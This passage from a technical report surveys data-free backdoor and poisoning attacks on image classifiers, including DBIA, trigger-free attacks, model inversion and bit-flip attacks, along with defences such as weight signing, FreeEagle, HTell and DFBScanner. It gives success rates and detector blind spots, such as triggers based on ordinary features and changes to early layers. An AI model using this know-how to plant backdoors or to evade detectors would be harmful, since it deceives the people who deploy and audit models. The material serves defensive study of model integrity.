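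DBIA trains on a single label, which is the charity's original problem. To limit the damage, it changes less than 6% of the weights, all in the network's last block, and uses PGD to limit how far each can move, applying the projection to the weights instead of the pixels. This limit is loose, since a weight can move by up to twice its size and even change sign, so the small number of weights probably matters more.

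The table gives accuracy on real test pictures and the success of the trigger, in percent.

| Task | Transformer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Success on unrelated pictures | Success on real pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ViT | 80.9 | 78.8 | 100.0 | 79.3 |
| ImageNet | DeiT | 82.7 | 81.6 | 100.0 | 97.4 |
| ImageNet | Swin | 82.4 | 81.1 | 99.2 | 98.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 99.4 | 96.6 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
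| CIFAR-10 | DeiT | 97.8 | 96.1 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Swin | 98.4 | 95.5 | 99.1 | 73.4 |

Even these small losses in accuracy matter on an accurate model. The ViT's error rate on CIFAR-10 rose about fivefold, from 0.65% to 3.36%.

The method failed on convolutional networks. A ResNet-50 lost 12 points of accuracy and a VGG19 lost 18, and each network gave the chosen label to only a third of triggered pictures. Lv and colleagues attribute this to the tools used to find what a convolutional network attends to, which are less precise than a transformer's own attention.

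In the 2023 study, Lv and colleagues compared the two approaches on the ImageNet ViT. Holding the outputs steady lowered accuracy by 0.43 points with 100% success, while DBIA lowered it by 1.90 points with 79.25% success. The methods differ in other ways too, but the result agrees with what Masana and colleagues found in continual learning, where steadying a network's responses worked better than steadying its weights.

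Two other attacks work without the training data. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Model Poisoning Attack on Neural Network Without Reference Data*, write the attacker's goal as the same two terms, although they have no pictures for computing the term that preserves the old behaviour. They retrain selected weights in the part of the network that computes features, and report success rates from 81% on skin-lesion images to 100% on CIFAR-100. Cao et al. (2024), in *Data Free Backdoor Attacks*, report 100% success with a negligible loss of accuracy. Since quite different methods get good results with a trigger, such results are weak evidence for any particular choice of substitute pictures.

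### Tests on stand-ins flatter the model

DBIA stops training when the trigger works on more than 99% of the unrelated pictures. At that point, it worked on only 79% of real ImageNet pictures against the ViT, and only 73% of real CIFAR-10 pictures against the Swin transformer. Lv and colleagues found a similar gap with the smallest trigger they tested, which worked on 74% of unrelated pictures and 52% of real ones. This is plausibly because real pictures contain features that the victim model recognises strongly, and these compete with the trigger. The charity mostly avoids this problem because its new examples are photographs of real sheepdogs, but it should still test on photographs from its own cameras if the three hundred came from somewhere else.

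Testing preservation on substitute data is a better guide, though it still tends to overestimate how much of the old behaviour survives. Lv and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the old and new models' logits on unrelated images and on images from the original task. The two values were usually close (0.989 and 0.986 for the ImageNet ViT), but the unrelated images gave the higher value for six of nine models. For CIFAR-10, the similarity was 0.9999 on unrelated images but 0.975 on the original task's images, and the model had lost a point of accuracy.

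Even a high cosine between the two models' logits on real photographs doesn't guarantee that they give the same answers. If one model's logits are 5.0 for wolf and 4.8 for dog, and the other's are 4.8 and 5.0, the cosine is 0.999 but the top answer is different. Comparing the two models' top answers on real photographs would show such changes.

### New behaviour without a trigger

*A Practical Trigger-Free Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack with the same form as the charity's task. A hypothetical attacker fine-tunes a face recogniser on photographs of Alice, who isn't registered, until it identifies her as a registered person. The attacker has only photographs of Alice, and these are natural pictures with no trigger, like the charity's pictures of sheepdogs. Before it collects any holiday photos, the charity is in the same position,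 with a breed of sheepdog in place of Alice and "dog" in place of the registered person.

The attack's loss adds three preserving terms to the one that teaches the new label:

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \alpha L_{\text{output}} + \beta L_{\text{attention}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{0,i})^2.$$

In this formula $\lambda$ is the weight of the last preserving term, not of the new behaviour. The three terms work as follows.

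- **Outputs.** $L_{\text{output}}$ is ordinary distillation from the original model.
- **Attention.** $L_{\text{attention}}$ compares heat maps of the parts of a picture that contributed most to each model's answer, so that the new model has to give similar answers for similar reasons.
- **Weights.** The last term penalises changes to important weights, where $F_i$ measures the importance of weight $i$. It is the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to that weight, with the victim's own answers as labels. Moving a weight of importance 100 by 0.01 costs as much as moving one of importance 1 by 0.1.

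All the terms use the attacker's own unperturbed pictures. Distillation therefore has the conflict described above, because the same photograph of Alice has both an old output and a new label. In agreement with the arithmetic, the changed model kept more of its accuracy as Wang and colleagues increased $\alpha$, but a very strong distillation term significantly lowered the success rate. Changing the weight penalty had less effect except at the extremes, where a very small penalty significantly lowered accuracy and a very large one lowered the success rate.

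Importance estimates have a similar weakness. If the charity computed $F_i$ on sheepdog photos, a weight that matters only for a badger's stripes would look unimportant and could change freely. The perturbed holiday photos might give better estimates because the victim's labels for them cover all twenty animals, but none of these studies tried that.

Wang and colleagues tested the attack on victim models that recognise 80 classes of CIFAR-100 (63.1% accuracy before the attack), 20 people (82.2%) and nine handwritten digits (98.7%). They describe the success rate as relatively high with accuracy maintained. However, they only require a success rate comparable to the victim's ordinary accuracy to count the attack as complete, because a natural kind of picture is harder to memorise than a trigger. For CIFAR-100 that would mean about 63%, far below the rates for triggers. The charity should probably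 expect a result closer to this than to the near-perfect scores for coloured squares.

They then moved both kinds of distillation to a separate set of auxiliary pictures, as in the charity's two-term loss. With photographs of faces from the same collection, accuracy and success both improved. On CIFAR-100, the auxiliary pictures helped very little. The researchers attribute this difference to faces resembling one another, whereas the auxiliary pictures for CIFAR-100 were too different from the victim's training data. That explanation fits badly with the earlier result that faces alone were enough to preserve the behaviour of ImageNet models. The penalties on weights may already have preserved most of the old behaviour here, leaving less for the auxiliary pictures to add. If the researchers are right, though, perturbing the auxiliary pictures could help in this case by adding features of the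 missing classes.

### Making the pictures from the model

Someone without suitable photographs can generate images from the victim model. Model inversion starts from an arbitrary image and adjusts its pixels to lower the model's loss for a chosen class, while penalising differences between neighbouring pixels to keep the result smooth. This is targeted PGD with no starting photograph or perturbation budget. When Wang and colleagues used faces generated this way for distillation, the attack on the face recogniser improved, although the faces usually didn't look much like the people they were meant to show.

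The drawback is the computing time. Trojaning Attack, an earlier backdoor method, inverts one picture for each class. For a recogniser of 2,622 people this took 5,000 minutes, about two minutes a picture. The finished backdoor worked 95.5% of the time and lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. In the same setting, Lv and colleagues used photographs of other faces and took 14 minutes to produce a backdoor that worked 96.9% of the time and lowered accuracy by 2.2 points. These times come from different computers, but Lv and colleagues also estimated how long DBIA and Trojaning Attack would each take on one graphics card, for a transformer with a thousand classes. DBIA would take under three minutes and Trojaning Attack 23 hours.

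Another source of information is batch normalisation. Many convolutional networks contain layers that rescale their internal activations, and these layers store the mean and variance that each activation had during training. The stored numbers come with the weights, so whoever holds the model also holds a rough statistical summary of the missing pictures. Ghavami, Sadati and colleagues (2021), in *BDFA*, start from random noise with random labels and adjust the pixels to lower

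$$\alpha \sum_l \Big(\|\mu_l - \tilde\mu_l\|_2^2 + \|\sigma_l - \tilde\sigma_l\|_2^2\Big) + \beta\, H(y, p),$$

where $\mu_l$ and $\sigma_l$ are the means and standard deviations that the synthetic pictures produce in layer $l$, and $\tilde\mu_l$ and $\tilde\sigma_l$ are the stored ones. The last part pushes each picture towards its label.

One attack uses synthetic pictures to break a model, not to preserve its behaviour. It flips a few of the bits that store the model's weights in memory, using the pictures to compute which bits matter most. Four flips lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 from 75.96% to 13.94%. Thirty flips lowered it to 3.6%, compared with 3.9% when the attack used real test pictures. The synthetic pictures were less effective against a VGG16 on CIFAR-10, leaving 24.3% accuracy, compared with 11.5% for real pictures.

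The gradients from such pictures evidently identify weights that also matter for real ones, which is encouraging for estimating importance without data. This is much weaker evidence that the gradients can help keep a model intact, because an attacker needs to find only a handful of sensitive weights to ruin a network, while preserving it requires controlling the effect of every weight that changes.

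The table compares the substitutes. All of them require the victim's weights, because all of these methods end by changing the model.

| Substitute | What else it needs | Reported cost | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated pictures with the victim's outputs | A collection of pictures | 1.2 hours for the ImageNet ViT | 0.3 to 2.0 points lost on image classifiers, 94–100% success |
| Unrelated pictures, few weights changed (DBIA) | A transformer as victim | 4 seconds to 7.5 minutes | 1.2 to 2.9 points lost, 73–100% success |
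| The new pictures themselves (trigger-free attack) | Nothing | 85 to 137 seconds | More accuracy kept means less success |
| Inverted pictures (Trojaning Attack) | Nothing | 5,000 minutes for 2,622 classes | 3.7 points lost, 95.5% success |
| Noise matched to stored statistics (BDFA) | Batch normalisation layers | About 500 steps per batch | Finds weights that ruin the model; no test of preservation |
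| Unrelated pictures after targeted PGD | A collection of pictures | Up to about 100 steps per picture | No test found for this use |

None of these studies used pictures from a generative model, such as one that produces images from written descriptions. The charity knows the names of its twenty animals, so it could generate several hundred pictures of badgers and record the victim's outputs on them. These pictures would resemble the missing data far more than even perturbed teapots do. They might still look too much like professional wildlife photographs, with the badger in focus and in daylight, whereas the contractor's cameras mostly caught part of a badger at night. The option also depends on classes that a description can capture, so it would be little use for a face recogniser, where each class is named after a private person.

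## Detecting and preventing the manipulation

The charity could change the classifier even though the contractor kept its photographs private, and someone with worse intentions could do the same. Suppose somebody alters the classifier to label any picture containing a small orange square "fox" and uploads it to a file-sharing site, where a nature reserve downloads it. The reserve wants to know whether its copy is safe to use, and the contractor wishes it had prevented the change.

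Withholding the photographs keeps them private and makes careless manipulation easier to notice, since a crude attack without them can ruin the model's accuracy. But the attacks by Lv and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues succeeded without the training data. Withholding the photographs also leaves the reserve with nothing to test its copy of the model on.

### Keeping the weights or signing them

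The surest way to stop outsiders from changing a model is to withhold the weights, but this also restricts honest users. If the contractor offered the classifier only through a web page, the charity couldn't repair the sheepdog mistake or run the classifier at a site without internet access, and nobody outside the company could inspect the model for a backdoor.

A contractor that does release the weights can let recipients check that they have the right file. A cryptographic hash turns a file of any size into a short number, and changing a single weight gives a different number. The reserve computes the hash of its download and compares it with the one the contractor published. An attacker who replaces the file on a website may also be able to replace the published hash, so the contractor should sign the hash with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.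 These checks take seconds, don't reduce the model's accuracy, and would expose the orange-square version.

A valid signature shows who released a file, but the publisher may have inserted the backdoor. Honest changes also change the file's hash, so after repairing the sheepdog mistake, the charity would have to sign its own version, and the reserve would have to decide whether to trust the charity. Abbasi and colleagues therefore call for records of where a model came from and audits of its weights, as well as integrity checks. They also describe attacks that flip bits in a computer's memory after the model has loaded. In one, the released model appears harmless until a single flipped bit activates the backdoor. The file on disk still matches its hash, so protection has to come from the hardware or from repeated checks of the weights in memory.

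### Testing on real pictures

If the reserve has labelled photographs, it can measure the classifier's accuracy on them. This would catch a clumsy attack like the one that cut ImageNet accuracy to 0.1%, but probably not a careful one. The backdoor that Lv and colleagues trained on faces lowered a transformer's accuracy by only 0.8 points. With 1,000 test pictures, the margin of error is about 2.5 points, three times that loss. The reserve would need about 10,000 pictures to bring the margin down to 0.8 points. Even then, the test would not show what the backdoor does, because none of the pictures would contain the orange square that triggers it.

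The test pictures should stay private. Someone who has them can include them in the part of the loss that preserves old behaviour, and the changed model will then do well on exactly those pictures.

A defender with clean pictures can also search for a trigger. For each class, Neural Cleanse, an early detector, looks for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign clean pictures to that class. It reports a backdoor if one class needs an unusually small pattern. In the tests in *FREEEAGLE* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), it caught every traffic-sign classifier with a small patch as the trigger, the kind of backdoor it was designed for. It caught only 21% when the patch worked only on some classes of picture, and it took ten hours per model.

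### How FreeEagle works without data

Fu and colleagues' backdoor detector, FreeEagle, needs the model's weights but no images. For a backdoor's trigger to work, the model's later layers have to prioritize the trigger's features over those of ordinary classes. This tends to raise the target class's probability slightly on other inputs too, for example to 0.01 instead of the expected 0.00001. FreeEagle looks for this increase in five steps.

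1. **Split the network.** It cuts the network at a middle layer, such as the eighth layer of a VGG-16, and examines only the part after the cut.
2. **Make a dummy input for each class.** This is a list of activations $r$ that the later layers confidently assign to class $c$. Starting from random values, gradient descent minimises
$$H\big(c,\, p(r)\big) + 0.005\,\|r\|_2,$$
where $H$ is the cross-entropy and the second term keeps the activations small. It does this twice per class and averages the results.
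3. **Record the other probabilities.** It runs the "badger" dummy through the later layers and notes the probabilities for the other nineteen animals, then does the same for every other dummy.
4. **Look for a class that stands out.** Let $v_c$ be the average probability that class $c$ gets from the dummies of other classes. The score is
$$M = \frac{\max_c v_c - Q_3}{Q_3 - Q_1},$$
where a quarter of the values $v_c$ lie below $Q_1$ and a quarter above $Q_3$.
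5. **Compare with a clean model.** The final score is the distance between $M$ and a typical value for clean models, which is 1.0 for colour pictures.

The last step is necessary because some classes resemble each other even in a clean model. In CIFAR-10, the "dog" dummy gives "cat" a fairly high probability, so "cat" already stands out. A weak backdoor can raise a second class to a similar level, which lowers $M$. In one example, $M$ was 0.96 for a clean model and 3.68 and 0.40 for two backdoored models. The final scores were 0.04, 2.68 and 0.60, so both backdoored models scored higher than the clean one. In the charity's classifier, "wolf" and "dog" are a similar pair.

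The table shows the percentage of backdoored models that FreeEagle detected, with thresholds that wrongly flagged at most 5% of clean models. The trigger was a patch, a faint pattern blended into the whole picture, or a photo filter (inverted colours for the greyscale digits). The trigger worked either on every class of picture or only on chosen classes.

| Task (number of classes) | Every class: patch | Every class: blended | Every class: filter | Chosen classes: patch | Chosen classes: blended | Chosen classes: filter |
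|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs (43) | 99 | 99 | 100 | 89 | 76 | 84 |
| ImageNet subset (20) | 99 | 86 | 99 | 74 | 73 | 78 |
| CIFAR-10 (10) | 98 | 73 | 85 | 71 | 72 | 74 |
| Handwritten digits (10) | 97 | 81 | 79 | 78 | 70 | 72 |

These rates use a separate threshold for each column and task, but the reserve doesn't know which kind of backdoor to expect. With a single threshold for all the models, FreeEagle caught 65% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 4% of the clean ones. The best of the five other detectors tested caught 33%. But if 100 of the 10,000 models on a sharing site had backdoors, FreeEagle would catch 65 of them and wrongly flag about 400 clean models, so only about one warning in seven would be correct.

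The detection method missed more backdoors when the trigger was an ordinary feature, such as a green meadow behind a sheep, catching 62% of them. It also does worse on tasks with few classes, because an outlier is harder to recognise among few values. It can also miss backdoors in the early layers. Against attacks designed this way, detection fell to 44% on traffic signs and 43% on CIFAR-10. However, the traffic sign backdoors that were hardest to detect worked on only about 5% of pictures containing the trigger.

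Inspecting one model took between 18 seconds and 18 minutes, and the time grows with the number of classes.

### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Newer detectors are much faster. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents HTell, which feeds random vectors into the network's last layers and averages the probability that each class receives. A backdoor tends to enlarge the region of feature space that belongs to its target class, so more of the random vectors land there. If "fox" receives far more than its share of the probability, HTell flags the model as backdoored and identifies "fox" as the target.

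The table shows results on 1,350 backdoored and 232 clean models. BARBIE is a 2025 detector that, like FreeEagle, analyses the later layers by gradient descent.

| Detector | Backdoored models caught (%) | Clean models flagged (%) | Average time per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse (needs clean pictures) | 47.2 | 15.1 | Over 24 hours for the largest task |
| FreeEagle | 35.0 | 12.5 | 9 minutes |
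| BARBIE | 87.9 | 59.1 | 1.7 hours |
| HTell | 99.0 | 1.7 | 12 milliseconds |

FreeEagle's rate here is about half of what Fu and colleagues reported. The new benchmark covers more kinds of attack and architecture, which may explain the drop, but HTell's own developers ran the comparison. BARBIE detected most of the backdoored models but also flagged more than half of the clean ones, so its warnings are nearly useless.

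DFBScanner, from Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, doesn't run the model at all. It looks for unusual weights in the final layer. Every triggered picture in training has the same label $t$, and the gradient on that class's weights is $p_t - 1$ times the picture's features. Since $p_t - 1$ is negative, training keeps adding those features to the weights of class $t$. The result may be a larger average weight, a larger bias or an odd spread of values, so DFBScanner combines up to 62 such measurements. It caught 97.2% of backdoored models in about a millisecond each on an ordinary processor. It flagged 1.0% of clean models in a small benchmark and 4.2% in the full one. (Its comparison table gives exactly the same figures for BARBIE as HTell's, although the sets of models differ, so at least one of those rows probably isn't a fresh measurement.)

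HTell and DFBScanner can inspect a model without pictures, but both need example models to set their thresholds. Yu and colleagues used 85 clean and 485 backdoored models for HTell, and more for DFBScanner, which compares each model with the average of clean ones. The version with the best results uses separate settings for each architecture and dataset. For a classifier of twenty animals, only the contractor has the photographs needed to train these example models.

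These results are weak evidence about models modified with substitute data. Fu and colleagues trained all the backdoored models in their FreeEagle tests on poisoned pictures from the task itself. The two 2026 benchmarks also consist mostly of models trained that way, usually with a tenth of the training pictures poisoned. HTell's benchmark also includes DFBA, the attack by Cao et al., which writes a backdoor directly into the weights without using any pictures. A backdoor added with photographs of faces might leave the same trace in the final layer, since its triggered pictures also share one label, but the trace might be fainter if the attacker changes the model only a little. HTell detected all 48 models when 10% of the training set was poisoned, but 43 when 1% was. Researchers could find out by running the detectors on the ImageNet models that Lv and colleagues modified.

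The charity's repair could also cause a false alarm. Its three hundred sheepdog pictures are all labelled "dog", so they increase the final-layer weights for "dog" in the same way as triggered pictures would, and a detector can't distinguish the repair from manipulation by the weights alone.

### Training the victim to have thicker boundaries

The contractor could also try to train a victim that gives poor results when someone perturbs pictures against it. Ilyas and colleagues found that adversarial training has this effect, at least with small budgets. In *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020) found a similar effect without adversarial training.

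They take a picture $x_r$ and a version $x_s$ perturbed into another class, and draw a straight line between them. Let $g(x)$ be the probability of the original class minus that of the new one. The boundary's thickness is the average length of the stretch where $g$ lies between two chosen values:

$$\Theta = \mathbb{E}\left[\|x_r - x_s\|_2 \int_0^1 \mathbf{1}\{\alpha < g(x(t)) < \beta\}\, dt\right], \qquad x(t) = t\,x_r + (1-t)\,x_s.$$

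With $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 0.75$, as in their measurements, the thickness is the distance over which the original class goes from a lead of 75 percentage points to a tie. In the linear victim with 3,072 weights of ±0.01, that lead corresponds to a margin of $\ln 7 \approx 1.95$. The margin changes by at most $\|w\|_2 \approx 0.55$ per unit of distance, so the thickness is about 3.5. Halving every weight would double the thickness.

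Yang and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues with four CIFAR-10 classifiers they had trained with different settings. The thicker the classifier's boundary, the less accurate the new networks were on real pictures. The classifier's own accuracy didn't explain this, since the best new networks came from pictures perturbed against a classifier that was trained without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and was only 91.8% accurate, compared with 94.3% for one trained with the penalty.

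The linear model doesn't predict this result. Halving the weights doesn't change their signs, so PGD would add the same pattern. In deep networks, the training methods that thicken boundaries presumably also change which features the network learns.

Mixup, one of the four settings, thickened the boundary and lowered the classifier's accuracy by only half a point, to 93.8%. Stronger methods lowered accuracy more. Noisy mixup, which also blends in pictures of pure noise, scored 94.4% on CIFAR-10 and 72.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 96.0% and 78.3% for ordinary mixup. Adversarial training scored 57.6% on CIFAR-100, a loss of about 20 points. It also takes roughly eleven times as much computing if every training step first runs ten steps of PGD.

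A thicker boundary may not do much to stop copying. The experiment used one-hot labels, but a copier can instead use the victim's full outputs on unperturbed photographs.

### Teachers that mislead on other pictures

Non-transferable learning tries to prevent that kind of copying too. The contractor trains the victim normally on wildlife and also chooses a second collection of pictures on which the model should be useless. The training loss is

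$$L = L_{\text{task}} - \min\big(1,\; \alpha\, L_{\text{out}}\, L_{\text{feat}}\big),$$

where $L_{\text{out}}$ and $L_{\text{feat}}$ measure how far the model's outputs and features on the second collection differ from those on wildlife. Training increases both differences, and the cap of 1 keeps this part from overwhelming the task. The model usually ends up giving all the excluded pictures the same answer, much as the CIFAR-10 teacher did with photographs of aircraft, but here the contractor intends it.

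Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Meets Non-Transferable Teacher*, tested how well this protects against distillation without data. The distillation methods they used train a generator to produce pictures on which student and teacher disagree, then train the student to match the teacher on those pictures. Disagreement with a non-transferable teacher is greatest on pictures like the excluded ones, so the generator increasingly produces pictures of that kind. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of students from three such methods on the teacher's real task.

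| Teacher's task | Excluded pictures | Teacher | DFQ | CMI | NAYER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (VGG) | CIFAR-10 | 93.4 | 89.1 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| House numbers (ResNet) | CIFAR-10 | 93.0 | 89.5 | 50.0 | 54.8 |
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet) | Digits | 91.1 | 57.4 | 34.0 | 49.4 |

In the first row, two methods produced students that did worse than guessing, while the third method's student lost only about four points. A contractor can't choose which method a copier will use, so the protection is unreliable. Hong and colleagues also propose a countermeasure that identifies the misleading synthetic pictures and keeps them out of normal distillation. It recovered much of the lost accuracy in most of their tests.

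They didn't test collected photographs perturbed towards chosen classes, but when they ran untargeted PGD on the excluded pictures, the teacher's predictions mostly stayed the same, even after many steps. If the contractor had excluded everyday photographs, few of the charity's holiday photos would probably be classified as their target animals at an ordinary perturbation budget.

The same technique can spread a backdoor. If the excluded collection consists of ordinary task pictures with a trigger added, students can inherit the response to the trigger. One student reached 70.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and gave the attacker's label to every triggered picture. So the reserve shouldn't assume that distilling a suspect classifier into a new one will remove a backdoor.

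Non-transferable training can also make a model useless on pictures that its users care about. One CIFAR-10 teacher scored 92.7% on its own test pictures but only 10.6% on the excluded collection, STL-10, which has nearly the same ten classes. If the contractor excluded photographs from other makes of camera, the classifier might fail on the reserve's photographs. Excluding everyday photographs would do less harm to people who only want to identify animals, but anyone who wanted to compress the classifier or teach it a new animal without the original data would lose a convenient substitute for that data.
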